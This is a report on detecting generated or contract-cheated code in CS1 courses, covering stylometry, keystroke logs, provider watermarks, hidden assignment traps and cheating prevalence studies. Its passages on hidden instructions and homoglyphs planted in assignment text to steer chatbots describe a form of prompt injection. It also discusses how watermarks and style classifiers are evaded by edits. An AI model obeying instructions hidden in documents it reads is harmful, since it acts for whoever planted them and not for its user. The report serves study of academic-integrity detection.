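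The test on students was harder because each had submitted only three or four programs, while the contestants were the most active in the archive and had many solutions each. CodeBERT therefore had to learn hundreds of students' styles from two or three examples each, and it may have learned almost nothing. A different method might learn more from so little data, although Yemets and Horváth report a similar gap with several other types of classifier.

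Horváth (2026), in *Evaluating Static and Process Evidence for Code Authorship in Programming Education*, got somewhat better but still weak results. Classifiers that used only the finished code named the right student 9.4% of the time on average, compared with 93.8% for programs from Kick Start, another Google contest.

Horváth also tested verification, which is closer to what a teacher needs. He measured the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to two programs by the same student than to two by different students. The average was 0.556, while guessing would give 0.5. Adding information from version histories, such as when students worked and how much they changed, raised it to 0.752. Both studies come from the same university, so researchers elsewhere still need to confirm them.

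### Why a student's profile is unreliable

An introductory course may not produce enough code to identify a student's style. In Caliskan-Islam and colleagues' experiments, accuracy stopped improving at around eight training programs, or roughly 550 lines. Some courses collect that much, and Dickey, who suggests stylometry as an extra check, points out that students who solve four problems a week soon build up a lot of code. But a CS1 course that sets five-line exercises would need over a hundred of them to reach 550 lines, and each would show little of the student's own style.

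Students often start from the same partly written program and follow the same lecture examples, and their teacher may also prescribe the function names and the algorithm. This makes their programs more alike. If programs for one assignment appear in both the training and test data, a classifier can score well by recognising the assignment instead of the student, which can mislead researchers.

The contestants' style was stable. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues trained a classifier on the 2012 programs of 25 people and correctly matched 24 of them to programs from 2014. Students' style is expected to change much faster as they learn. A student who wrote the first version of the price program in week two may well write the second version in week six, because the course has since covered `for` loops and comments.

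Dickey gives the example of a student whose first five assignments are sloppy and use only basic constructs, while the sixth is elegant and uses advanced features. Software would correctly flag the sixth as unusual. The student may have paid someone to write it, or may have gone to office hours and understood the material. A new code editor or permitted help from an AI assistant could cause a similar change.

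The method assumes that the student wrote the earlier programs in the profile. Manoharan and Speidel's point about students who always hire the same ghostwriter also applies to a student who has used one chatbot since the first week. The new submission will match the profile because the chatbot wrote both. If that student then writes an assignment alone, it will not match.

A teacher could avoid this by building the profile from programs that students wrote under supervision. But these programs would be few and short, and students may write differently under time pressure than at home.

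### Imitating a student's style

Someone who has samples of a student's code could also try to imitate it. Choi and colleagues tested two tools, both older than ChatGPT, that rewrite one programmer's code to resemble another's. They report that one had fooled two older classifiers, including the one by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, in about four out of five attempts.

The imitations misled the language models less often. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o wrongly attributed 12 or 13 of 100 imitations to the person imitated, depending on the tool. It had made the same mistake with 8 of 100 unaltered programs in the earlier test, so the imitation had little effect.

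This is only mildly reassuring, because the tools apply predefined kinds of changes, such as replacing one type of loop with another. A current language model can write a new program from scratch and would probably be much better at copying a student's habits. Tihanyi and colleagues list deliberate "style spoofing" among the risks that still need research, and Horváth's study doesn't cover imitation either.

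### Giving the comparison to a person

Horváth argues that software could help teachers decide which submissions to look at more closely, but should not be used to identify a culprit. Dickey similarly suggests that a warning might lead to an interview. Such a tool could be useful even if it were often wrong, as long as it improved the teacher's judgment.

*Can software improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?* (Dawson, Sutherland-Smith and Ricksen, 2019) tested this on written assignments. The researchers gave 24 experienced markers bundles of 20 assignments, including six bought from contract cheating sites. The markers first judged each assignment without the software. They could then change their minds after seeing a report from an early version of a Turnitin product that compares a student's submission with their previous work.

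The markers found 48% of the bought assignments without the report and 59% with it, and the number of honest assignments they wrongly flagged did not change significantly. This is a useful improvement, but they still missed about two in five bought assignments, even though they knew they were looking for contract cheating. It is also hard to tell how much the report contributed, because every marker saw it on a second reading, and rereading an assignment may help by itself.

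It is also unclear how well the result would carry over to programs. According to Turnitin's *machine learning effective in catching contract cheating*, the report analysed features such as the length and complexity of sentences, and recommended whether to investigate but did not give a verdict. A short program contains much less material of this kind. The report also showed when someone had created and last modified the document, so some of the improvement may have come from that information rather than from the analysis of style.

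## What does the record of how a program was written add?

Two students can hand in the same five-line program, one after typing, running and correcting it for a quarter of an hour, and the other a minute after pasting it in. Process data, the record of how a program was written, captures this difference, which the finished text does not show. It is good evidence that a large piece of a program was added all at once, but much weaker evidence of where that piece came from.

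### What editors record

Process data ranges in detail from submissions alone to every keystroke, as Edwards, Hart and Shrestha explain in *Review of CSEDM Data and Introduction of Two Public CS1 Keystroke Datasets*.

A keystroke log lists each edit with its time, its place in the file and the characters added or removed. Many logs also include test runs, error messages and pastes, and software can replay the whole session like a video. Editor snapshots are copies of the file saved at intervals, say every 30 seconds. Software compares each copy with the previous one to work out what changed. A version history, which some courses at Purdue University use, also consists of saved copies, but these may be hours apart.

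Suppose two students submit the rocket program, which is 143 characters long. Their records might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Typed the program | Pasted the program |
|---|---:|---:|
| Characters inserted | 190 | 143 |
| Characters deleted | 47 | 0 |
| Largest single insertion | 22 | 143 |
| Share of insertions that arrived at once | 12% | 100% |
| Pauses of two seconds or more | 35 | 1 |
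| Test runs | 6 | 1 |

Deletions suggest that a student was correcting mistakes. Researchers generally interpret pauses as a sign of thinking, according to *Pausing While Programming* (Shrestha, Leinonen and colleagues, 2022).

The features depend on definitions that vary between tools. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026), a study of a Utah State University course, counts any edit that inserts more than two characters as a paste, including an accepted suggestion from an AI. Codio, which runs a platform for programming courses, says that work edited at more than four characters per second is very likely to be plagiarised. But in a 2019 CS1 course that Davalos and Zhang analysed, the median gap between keystrokes was 176 milliseconds, or almost six characters per second. Students who typed at that speed would exceed Codio's limit unless they paused.

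### Delegation stands out, but collaboration does not

Davalos and Zhang published the most direct test of these features in September 2026, using three public datasets:

- RealHumanEval covers 243 programmers who did short tasks with an AI assistant. It has a snapshot every 15 to 45 seconds and shows when they accepted a suggestion or copied code from a chat.
- CoAuthor contains 1,447 sessions in which 63 people wrote stories and essays with suggestions from GPT-3.
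- The 2019 CS1 dataset contains 5.1 million keystrokes from 487 students, all from before language models could do the work.

They first compared each programmer's intervals with and without AI code. Among the 45 programmers with enough data, intervals that included AI code added 188 characters on average, compared with 51 for the others. In the CS1 dataset, only 0.2% of 1,331 traces (records of one student's work) had an insertion of more than 100 characters. The contrast was weaker in prose writing, where AI insertions averaged 68 characters and the writers' own bursts of typing averaged 36.

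The programmers discarded 62% of the autocomplete suggestions they had accepted, and only 14% survived intact in the final program. Writers, by contrast, kept 93% of the characters the AI had inserted. A log of how a program was written can therefore contain evidence of AI help that left little trace in the finished code.

No public dataset included wholesale delegation, so Davalos and Zhang simulated it. Each of their 150 simulated traces begins with one or two large insertions, followed by small edits and gaps drawn from the records of people who worked without AI. They trained a random forest to sort these traces and 219 real ones into three groups. Its seven features measured the size and unevenness of insertions, deletions and the time between snapshots. None of them identified which code came from AI. The table gives three of the medians and the F1 score for each group.

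| | No AI (88 traces) | Some AI (131) | Simulated delegation (150) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Largest insertion between snapshots, in characters | 167 | 354 | 685 |
| That insertion's share of all insertions | 8% | 8% | 82% |
| Deletion ratio | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| F1 | 0.590 | 0.701 | 0.997 |

The classifier detected almost all of the simulated delegation and misclassified only one of the 219 real traces as delegation. It was much worse at distinguishing people who had used some AI from people who had used none. The results for prose were similar, with an F1 of 0.998 for delegation and one mistake in 1,447 real sessions.

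This outcome suits courses that permit some use of AI. It is less helpful in a course that bans AI completely, where a student can break the rules without standing out by accepting one small suggestion after another. Such a student may also do very little thinking. The writers who kept nearly all the AI's text still looked like ordinary collaborators, because the text had arrived in small pieces.

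### What the simulation leaves open

Davalos and Zhang defined delegation as one or two huge insertions followed by light editing, then gave the classifier features that measure both. They acknowledge that this partly builds in the result. When they removed the most informative feature, the F1 for code fell only to 0.977, but the remaining features included other measures of insertion size. They also point to a study in which Crossley and colleagues separated composed essays from transcribed ones with 99% accuracy. Its data came from real people, but the transcribers were retyping prose rather than pasting code.

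The low false positive rate is better supported because it comes from real work. But one mistake in 219 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%. In a class of 200 with ten assignments, a 2.5% rate would produce about 50 wrong flags. The programmers also did short tasks under laboratory conditions and had little reason to bring in work from another editor or an earlier assignment.

CS1 exercises are also so short that snapshots 30 seconds apart might not distinguish typing a program from pasting it. At the median speed in the 2019 course, a student could type about 170 characters in that time, which is more than the whole rocket program contains. Davalos and Zhang suggest that a snapshot every 45 seconds is enough, but this seems more plausible for longer programs than for five-line ones.

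Some students would also try to avoid detection. The classifier still caught 82.5% of simulated cases designed to evade it. However, students can forge timing, and a detector that relies on timing alone would miss a convincing forgery.

### Letting teachers see the process

Other tools leave the interpretation to a teacher. *Editrail* describes a system that draws a student's work as a timeline, with red for code pasted from an AI assistant, green for accepted suggestions and pink for typed code that closely resembles the assistant's output. The system can make these distinctions because it records the student's conversations with GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT as well as the edits.

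In a test of *Editrail*, 12 people, mostly teaching assistants and tutors, answered questions about how programmers had used AI in recorded sessions. Their average accuracy was 0.79 with the timeline and 0.31 with only the code and chat logs, but the timeline did not make them significantly faster. The comparison favoured the timeline because many questions were about which code came from AI, which the colours largely showed. The researchers have not yet tested the system in a classroom, where students could use an assistant that it doesn't record.

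The participants also disagreed about what repeated changes to AI-generated code meant. Some thought they showed a student checking and exploring the code, while others thought they showed a student struggling. A fuller record can show what a student did and still leave it unclear whether that helped the student learn.

Taveter and Lepp (2026), in *From Idea to Classroom in Days*, describe a tool for reading logs from the Python editor Thonny. The tool can replay a session, show how much code was present when the student first ran the program, and distinguish pastes within a file from pastes that came from outside the editor. A table of the whole class helps teachers choose which logs to open. In an example from 2022, one student's log covers two minutes and a single run, and 97.8% of the text was pasted. Two other students have identical entries, including 1,259 events and 81 runs each,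 which is hard to explain unless both submitted the same log.

Five teachers tried the tool in a course with 160 students in February 2026 and said it helped them find solutions that were largely copied. The tool had also flagged every known case of plagiarism in older logs. Taveter and Lepp do not report how many honest students it flagged, so its precision is unknown.

### Real coursework

*Tapping into Student Behavior Insights to detect struggle in CS programming assignments* (Beal, Leung and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool used on 44 exercises in an introductory Java course with 73 students. The researchers work for zyBooks, which sells the tool. It flags students when pasted text makes up more than half of what they entered, or when their working time, test runs or submissions differ greatly from the rest of the class.

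One student typed the first few programs but then began deleting the starting file, pasting in a complete solution and removing its detailed comments. The student finished 22 exercises in a minute or less and once pasted in the assignment's instructions, then immediately deleted them. These actions suggest much more strongly than anything in the submitted programs that the student was delegating whole exercises.

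Another student worked alone for about 20 minutes and scored 8 out of 10, then came back two weeks later and pasted in a completely different solution. Beal and colleagues found 104 cases of this general pattern, involving 39 of the 73 students. Most of these students had worked for 5 to 15 minutes before pasting. On average, 95.5% of the submitted content was pasted, so anyone who saw only the final programs would think the students had hardly tried. The researchers relied mainly on wordy comments in the pasted code to infer that AI had written it, and they do not report checking this with the students.

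The tool also flagged a student who appeared to be working honestly. This student spent 37 minutes on one exercise and ran the program dozens of times, far more than the class average. Beal and colleagues suspect that the average was low because most classmates had used outside sources. If so, comparing students with their class becomes less reliable as cheating becomes more common.

A CS1 course at North Carolina State University used a tool called Provena to record keystrokes in spring 2026. *I never knew what Provena did* (Tran, Brown and Price, 2026) summarises an analysis of logs from one project. Most students whose work instructors rated highly suspicious had typed their code, so counting pastes would have missed them. They still stood out because they had spent little time actively working and had written the code from top to bottom with few changes. However, the ratings were only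 suspicions, and an instructor who knows the usual warning signs may rate students as suspicious because their work shows those signs.

The clearest field result for keystroke screening comes from online research studies. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026) reports on 928 paid participants in three studies between May and July 2025. Software flagged people who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer. The researchers then checked each flagged answer against the keystrokes to see whether the person could have typed it. About 9% of all participants had submitted answers consistent with AI use or other outside help. These participants were also more than twice as likely as the others to share a location with another participant, which could mean that some used proxies.

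This shows that such screening can work outside a laboratory, but not how many cases the software missed. Davalos and Zhang note that the software misses answers written partly with AI. Programmers also have many more honest reasons to paste than people answering a survey do.

### Innocent reasons for a sudden insertion

Davalos and Zhang point out that students can look as if they delegated the work when they write a program in another editor, work offline, dictate it or start from the teacher's template. Tran and colleagues describe a CS1 course in which Syndergaard and Edwards let students check their own logs for signs of plagiarism. The check flagged nearly every file because students had to paste in starter code at the beginning of the assignments.

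*PasteTrace* (McDonald, Robertson and Peruma, 2025) reports other examples from a test of an editor that tracks where pasted code comes from. Students in two introductory courses at the University of Hawaiʻi had permission to plagiarise a difficult assignment. One pasted in a large section from another project on the same computer, then spent around eight hours over about a week debugging and improving it. The researchers judged this honest work. Another student moved code from a separate project and said this was because a fault had stopped the editor from saving. The move erased the record of how the student had typed the code.

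One student followed a video of somebody writing the program and typed the code in the same order, so the log contained no large paste from outside. The researchers could not decide whether another student's work was legitimate.

Knowing the source of a paste can resolve some of these cases. A teacher can dismiss a paste that matches the starter code or comes from the student's own project. Code from outside the editor is harder to judge, since the log may look the same whether the code came from ChatGPT or from the student's other laptop. Davalos and Zhang therefore argue that a teacher can treat a flag as a reason to talk to the student, but not as proof of misconduct.

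### Privacy and differences between students

A keystroke log shows a teacher every false start, as well as when and how long a student worked. *Editrail* may also collect conversations with ChatGPT that have nothing to do with the course. Students can turn off its tracking at any time, which protects their privacy but also lets them cheat without being tracked.

UC Berkeley's CS 61A describes a more limited approach in *Provenance* (2026). Its extension records only the assignment folder and keeps the log on the student's computer, where the student can read it before submitting it. Staff may look at a submitted log if something suggests that the student did not write the solution. Students who forget to record their work can still submit it, but staff may contact them.

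The University of San Francisco's CS 326, as described in *Academic Integrity and AI*, records even less. Its exercise tool saves a copy of the code and the time when an exercise passes, and the course page tells students this. The method intrudes very little, but it provides little information about how the program developed.

A course could also log only the size and timing of changes, which is all Davalos and Zhang's features need, without storing what students typed. But the teacher then couldn't see whether a suspicious insertion was starter code, and might question more students who hadn't cheated.

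Tran and colleagues surveyed the North Carolina students about being recorded and analysed 73 responses from a class of 158. Only 22% said they felt pressure from the recording, and 14% said it made them less willing to experiment or make mistakes. Half worried that Provena might wrongly treat their normal habits as suspicious. Even so, 70% would be happy to keep using it if it had no bugs, and some liked having proof of their own work.

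These results may be too favourable. Fewer than half of the class took part, one of the researchers designed Provena, and instructors did not use it to accuse anyone that term. Many students also did not know what they were accepting, since only 56% said they understood what data Provena collected. Some thought it only counted keystrokes or checked for pasting.

An earlier study, *Plagiarism Deterrence in CS1 Through Keystroke Data* (Hart, Mano and Edwards, 2023), found that students plagiarised less when they had to submit keystroke logs. It too found that anxiety was the main drawback for students. Most viewed the logging positively, although a small share found it invasive. When Syndergaard and Edwards later let students delete parts of their logs, few did so, and their reported comfort hardly changed.

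The same data can also help students. Kofune (2026) found in *Predicting Struggling Students in CS1 Programming Using Keystroke-Level Editing Features* that keystrokes from the start of an exercise help predict who will remain stuck. With that warning, a teacher could offer help before the student looks for a finished solution elsewhere.

Students also differ in how they type. Davalos and Zhang cite evidence that people writing in a second language pause and type in bursts differently from people writing in their first. Students who dictate because of a disability may produce large insertions, and experienced programmers may need few corrections. A detection threshold based on one group could wrongly flag students in another group more often.

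One response is to compare students with their own usual behaviour, as Davalos and Zhang did when they measured the size of AI insertions. In a course, this requires earlier logs of honest work, so it has the same weakness as a profile of a student's coding style. Davalos and Zhang also recommend measuring false positive rates for different groups before using a tool, but a course would need to know which group each student belongs to. Tran and colleagues did not collect such information in their survey because it could have identified students and made them less candid about unauthorised help.

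## Can a mark planted in advance expose copied answers?

A mark hidden in an answer before the student receives it can be strong evidence of where the answer came from if it later appears in the submission. The company that runs the language model can plant one, and so can the teacher who writes the assignment or a seller whom the student hires. Unlike a keystroke log, a mark doesn't require students to work in an editor that records their typing. But short programs leave model companies little room for a mark, and no mark measures how much of the work the student did.

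### How a model can mark what it writes

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* briefly describes a well-known method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. Before the model chooses each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. The lists keep changing, so a reader sees nothing odd, but anyone with the key can reconstruct them and count the green tokens.

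Suppose the green list always contains a share γ of the vocabulary, and a text has *T* tokens, of which *g* are green. Without a watermark, about γ*T* tokens should be green by chance. The detector calculates

z = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds that expectation.

If γ is 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 130 green tokens has a z-score of about 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

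In a program of 200 tokens, the syntax might fix 160. The watermark can't influence those, so about 80 of them are green by chance. Of the 40 tokens the model was free to choose, 32 are green, which brings the total to 112 and gives a z of only about 1.7. Roughly one unmarked program in 20 would score at least that high, so a teacher who used that score as the threshold would flag about ten students in an honest class of 200.

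The detector can do much better by ignoring the fixed tokens. Of the 40 free tokens, 32 are green, compared with an average of 20 by chance, which gives a z of about 3.8. An unmarked program would have at least 32 green tokens in about one in 11,000 cases.

SWEET, which Lee and colleagues published in 2024, relies on this idea. It marks and tests only high-entropy tokens, where the model had several plausible options. According to *CODE ACROSTIC* (2025), a later method called EWD replaces the entropy cut-off with weights, so that a token counts for more if the model had more freedom. Other researchers use the programming language's grammar. *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals* (2026) describes a scheme by Kim and colleagues that marks only tokens that aren't part of the syntax. The paper's own method works out which tokens the grammar allows at each point, so that the mark doesn't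 produce invalid code.

These methods can still fail to detect the mark after someone edits the program. *CODE ACROSTIC* found that one simple edit, which doesn't change what the code does, greatly reduced the share of marked programs that SWEET and EWD detected. Its own scheme withstands that edit better, but a student could make many other edits.

Very short programs are a more basic problem, because they have few free tokens to test. If ten of the rocket exercise's 50 or so tokens are free and all ten are green, an unmarked program still has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of the same result. In a course where 200 students each wrote ten such programs without a mark, about two of the programs would get that result by chance.

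A teacher could combine several exercises by the same student. If ten programs together have 100 free tokens and 80 are green, z is 6, which is very strong evidence that the model wrote some of the code. But the combined score wouldn't show which of the ten programs the student wrote alone.

### Do the big providers mark code?

The largest providers now watermark at least some of their text, mostly with methods that avoid favouring particular words. Normally, a random number determines which of several plausible tokens the model uses. With a watermark, the software derives each number from a secret key and the preceding words, and someone with the key can check whether the token choices fit those numbers. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method. Google uses SynthID-Text in Gemini, according to QS's *Mark my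 words*.

These watermarks work quite well on longer prose. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, was detectable in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones, at a target false positive rate of 1%. Mistral reports detecting 91–95% of 256-token responses with its own method, at a target false positive rate of 0.1%.

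Editing quickly weakens the signal. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article, reports OpenAI's figures for 400-token texts. Detection fell from 92% to 66% when synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and to 17% when they replaced 25%.

Detection was also substantially worse on mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. Code is likely to have the same problem. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025) describes code as particularly difficult to watermark because the next token is often almost certain. However, the two watermarks it proposes did well in its tests on predictable text.

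Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* states that the company's watermark covers all text from supported models worldwide, including output from its coding agent, Claude Code. Code generally carries less of the mark than other text because the software doesn't apply it where a different token would break the program. Much of the mark in code may be in the comments, where the wording is fairly arbitrary.

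OpenAI's position on code is less clear. On 5 October 2026 it announced that it would watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in the European Union over the following weeks. Outside the EU, business customers who build on its models can switch the watermark on, but ChatGPT and Codex don't use it by default. Bonk (2026) includes code in the headline, *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*, while Rijo describes the plan as covering text from Codex and gives no detection rates for programs.

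European law doesn't require any of these companies to mark programs. The AI Act obliges providers to make generated text, images, audio and video recognisable to software. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and on 2 December for systems already on the market. But the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists source code among the outputs the duty doesn't cover. The law firm William Fry explains that the Commission's guidelines treat code as a technical output. The accompanying voluntary code of practice also leaves out texts under 200 tokens, according to United Nations University, so answers to most CS1 exercises would be too short even if the rules did cover source code.

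Most teachers couldn't check for a watermark. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview that educational organisations are eligible to join. OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations, and says it hasn't made its tool public because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Google's SynthID Detector accepts images, video and audio, according to Search Engine Journal. Each company's key detects only its own watermark, so a university would need access to several detectors. It would still miss text from models that anyone can download and run without a watermark.

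### Traps in the assignment text

Teachers can plant a mark without a company's help by hiding an instruction in the assignment, for example in white text on a white page. Students won't see the instruction when they read the page, but they will copy it if they paste all of the text into a chatbot.

For the rocket exercise, the hidden text might ask for a loop variable called `kestrel`. Hardly any student would pick that name independently, so finding it in a submission is much stronger evidence of copying than a low perplexity score. The trap fails if the model ignores the instruction or points it out, or if the student reads the code and wonders about the name. So it is most likely to catch students who submit a model's answer without reading it.

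Other traps alter the assignment so that models give a wrong answer, which can discourage cheating as well as expose it. Salim, Yang, Cooper and colleagues tested this in *Impeding LLM-assisted cheating in introductory programming assignments via adversarial perturbation* (2024). In their user study, the alterations together lowered the average correctness score by 77%, but the effect depended partly on whether participants noticed them.

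*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) cites earlier work on programming problems which indicates that students do the work themselves when AI tools can't answer correctly. The researchers first look for words or symbols that suggest a model has memorised a problem, and change the problem accordingly. They then replace some characters with homoglyphs, which look the same but have different character codes, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a". This disrupts how a model divides the text into tokens. In May 2026 the researchers reported that the method fooled all the popular models.

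Arizona State University's *Outsmarting AI in the classroom* (2026) describes IntegrityShield, which makes small changes to the exam document that people don't see but that lead AI systems to answer in predictable ways. The university reports that IntegrityShield identified AI-assisted submissions with about 90% reliability in tests with ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. A demonstration version, described in *Integrity Shield* (2026), lets teachers preview the marks and compare how well AI systems do before and after adding them.

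*DoPE* (2026), which hides decoys in exam documents, reports a detection rate of 91.4% and a false positive rate of 8.7%. At those rates, in a class with 40 generated and 160 honest submissions, a teacher would correctly flag about 37 students and wrongly flag about 14. That is too many wrong flags for a method that seems to offer strong evidence. A trap based on wrong answers is more likely to wrongly flag honest students than one based on a strange variable name, because people can make the same mistake as a model.

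The 77% drop dates from 2024, but the homoglyph, IntegrityShield and *DoPE* results come from the first half of 2026, so such traps could still work on models at that time. Developers have released newer models since, and they have good reason to make these models resistant, because hidden instructions can also be used to attack AI agents, which may read a malicious web page or email while working for someone. A model that follows every instruction it finds in a document would be unsafe to use as an agent. Teachers would therefore have to test each trap on current models before every assignment, because a trap might stop working within a semester.

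### When a trap catches the wrong student

Screen readers, which blind and partially sighted students use to hear a page, may read hidden text aloud because they work from the underlying text and usually ignore its colour. A student who hears "call the loop variable `kestrel`" would reasonably treat it as part of the assignment. If she follows it, the program she wrote herself will carry the mark that is supposed to prove cheating.

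Homoglyphs can also make a screen reader mispronounce a word or spell out a strange character. In a programming course, they can cause problems for sighted students too. If a function name in the assignment contains a Cyrillic "a", a student who copies the name into her editor and later types it with a Latin "a" will get an error whose cause she can't see. Her program may also fail the automatic tests, which look for an exact name.

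The teacher could give a clean copy to students who use screen readers. This works only if those students have told the university about their disability, and it singles them out. One of them might also share the clean copy with friends who are having trouble with the official one.

Hidden instructions can also mislead students who use AI within the rules. A student who pastes the assignment into a chatbot to have a sentence translated or explained may get a confusing reply. If she then uses the odd variable name because the chatbot mentioned it, her submission will look the same as one written entirely by a model.

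### A seller who works for the university

Researchers at Georgia Tech tried to catch students who paid other people to do their homework. In *Jack Watson* (2019), Graziano and colleagues describe a bot that posed as a contractor and searched auction sites for assignments from the university's courses. Manoharan and Speidel explain that when the bot found one, it alerted the instructor, who supplied a watermarked solution for the bot to offer the student. If the student bought and submitted this solution, software could recognise the watermark.

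The instructor controlled the entire solution and could choose a watermark that was very unlikely to occur by chance, without relying on word probabilities. Even a short program can contain such a mark if it has room for one unusual detail.

The bot identified only nine students, according to an August 2019 post by the contract cheating researcher Thomas Lancaster, quoted in Study International. Lancaster was unsure what he thought of the ethics. The bot could supply a marked program only if the student chose its bid over the others.

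An expert on essay mills compared the scheme to entrapment, according to Times Higher Education's *AI bot poses as essay writer for hire to catch contract cheaters* (2019). The comparison is only partly fair, because entrapment usually means persuading people to do something they wouldn't otherwise have done, and these students had already advertised for someone to do their homework. But the university did deceive its own students to supply the forbidden solution. A student who might otherwise have found no seller, or changed their mind, could face a misconduct case because the university made the sale.

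Language models have since removed much of the opportunity for this kind of trap, because a student who asks ChatGPT for a program doesn't post a request that a bot can bid on. Cui and colleagues took up "answer watermarking" in 2024, but a teacher can mark an answer only if the student gets it from a source the teacher can influence.

### What a match proves

A provider's watermark is evidence that its model produced some of the text. Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Davalos and Zhang likewise say that the watermark is the same whether a student delegated the work to a model and lightly edited the result or really collaborated with it.

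A watermark detector may even give a higher score to a student who wrote all her own code than to one who had Claude write the entire program. This could happen if the first student asked Claude to add detailed comments, which contain plenty of words that can carry the watermark, and the second submitted a short program without comments, which has almost none. If a teacher used Claude to write the starter code, every submission might also contain traces of the watermark.

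*Watermark in the Classroom* (2025) argues that teachers need to separate permitted from forbidden help, which current watermarks can't do directly. The education writer akesha adds in *A watermark is not proof* that students with permission to use AI, including multilingual students and students with disabilities, may be overrepresented among those with marked work. Students who thoroughly rework a model's text may leave no mark.

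A planted instruction is evidence only that the assignment text went through a model and that part of the reply reached the submission. Georgia Tech doesn't allow students to send a complete problem description to an AI assistant, so that evidence could be enough to establish a breach there. It would not show wrongdoing in the Bar-Ilan course, because students were free to use AI.

Jack Watson's mark is the hardest to explain away, because the solution did not exist until the instructor made it for a particular buyer. The student who submitted it may still have got it from a friend who bought it. Copying from a friend is usually an offence too, but a different one, and the instructor would need the record of the sale to tell whether the student bought the solution or copied it.

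## How many students submit generated code, and what do they learn?

Nobody has directly counted how many programming students submit generated code against the rules. The most detailed estimate comes from a large C course at Purdue University, where staff concluded that nearly half of the class had done so at least once in spring 2026. Students who rely on generated code tend to do worse in supervised exams. Experiments suggest that using a model can reduce what students learn from an exercise, but weaker students may also be more likely to have a model write their code. It is unclear how much each contributes to the lower marks.

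### Why the estimates differ

Researchers identify different students depending on whether they ask students what they did, look for signs of generated code in submitted programs, or compare students' homework with their results in supervised exams.

Suppose a student asks ChatGPT for one difficult function, studies it until she understands it and types it into a program she otherwise wrote herself. If her course forbids this and she answers a survey honestly, she will be counted as having cheated. Detection software may find no sign of generated code, because she wrote most of the program, and she may do well in the exam. One of her classmates writes all his homework himself but panics in exams. He would report no cheating and the software would find no generated code, but his exam mark would be far below his homework mark, as it would be if ChatGPT had written all his homework.

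### What students admit

*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports that 94% of 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the UK had used generative AI to help with assessed work. This figure doesn't measure cheating, because the most common use was asking for an explanation of a concept (61%) and some courses encourage or require students to use AI. Only 12% had put AI-generated text directly into assessed work, up from 3% two years earlier. The survey covered students in all subjects, and only 17% had used AI to write code for any purpose that academic year.

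*Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* is Kaléu Delphino's 2025 pilot study of one class in Georgia Tech's online master's programme in computer science. Students reported how often they had used AI to generate code for assignments when this was not allowed. Of the 49 who gave valid responses, 28% admitted doing so at least once. Among the 40 who had ever generated code with AI, the figure was 35%.

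More than half of the class's roughly 120 students are missing from these results. The rate for the whole class would be about 12% if none of the missing students had broken the rules and about 71% if all of them had. Delphino warns against treating the class as representative of computing students. The question also covered any amount of code in any course, and most respondents used AI tools to fix bugs, so the 28% is not an estimate of how many students had AI write entire assignments.

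Many computing students admitted to cheating long before ChatGPT. Delphino cites a 2003 study by Sheard and colleagues in which almost 80% of about 500 undergraduate computing students said they had cheated in some way. A high rate of admitted AI use may therefore partly reflect a change in how students cheat.

### Four markers in an Illinois course

*Plagiarism in the Age of Generative AI* (Chen, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) compares two semesters of an introductory Python course for students of non-technical subjects at the University of Illinois, with 550 students in autumn 2022 and 433 in spring 2023. ChatGPT came out near the end of the autumn semester. In the spring, some students finished their homework very fast. One took 17 seconds to read a question and produce a seven-line program.

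The researchers read correct solutions that were unusually different from the rest of the class's and identified four markers of copied work:

- syntax that the course had not taught
- comments, which the course did not ask for
- a `print` statement in a task that did not require one
- code outside the function that students had to write

This answer to an invented task, doubling every number in a list, has all four:

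```python
def double_all(numbers):
    # Create a new list with each number doubled
    return [n * 2 for n in numbers]

print(double_all([1, 2, 3]))
```

A student who knew only what the course had taught would probably have used an ordinary loop and written nothing after the function. But a careful student might well add a comment or a test, so any of the markers can also appear in code that a student wrote.

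To estimate how many of the marked homework answers were students' own work, Chen and colleagues used the course's supervised exams, where students could not reach ChatGPT or sites such as Chegg. The markers were about ten times as common in homework as in exams, so the researchers infer a figure of about 10%. They call this a false positive rate, but it implies a precision of about 90%. The 10% may be too low, because students who comment and test their code at home may not have time to do so in an exam.

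The markers missed about 15% of the solutions that Chen and colleagues collected from ChatGPT and answer sites. The researchers acknowledge that the true miss rate may be higher, because they chose questions on which the markers were already common.

By this measure, copying increased modestly between the two semesters, by 0.43 standard deviations. A separate comparison also suggested an increase. Students took a similar quiz without supervision before each supervised exam, and their quiz scores exceeded their exam scores by a wider margin in the spring.

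Students also seem to have moved from copying answer sites to copying ChatGPT. Comments became more common in their homework, while unnecessary `print` statements and test code became rarer, and ChatGPT's solutions differed from those on answer sites in the same ways. Syntax that had not been taught fits this explanation less well, because it became more common in homework even though it appeared about equally often in both sources.

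### What Argus found at Purdue

The Illinois study covers only the first months of ChatGPT. Racovan and colleagues used their detector, Argus, to follow Purdue's second programming course up to spring 2026. They analysed 42,695 homework submissions from six spring semesters, all taught by the same professor with similar assignments. The submissions cover 3,893 student-semesters (one student's work in one semester).

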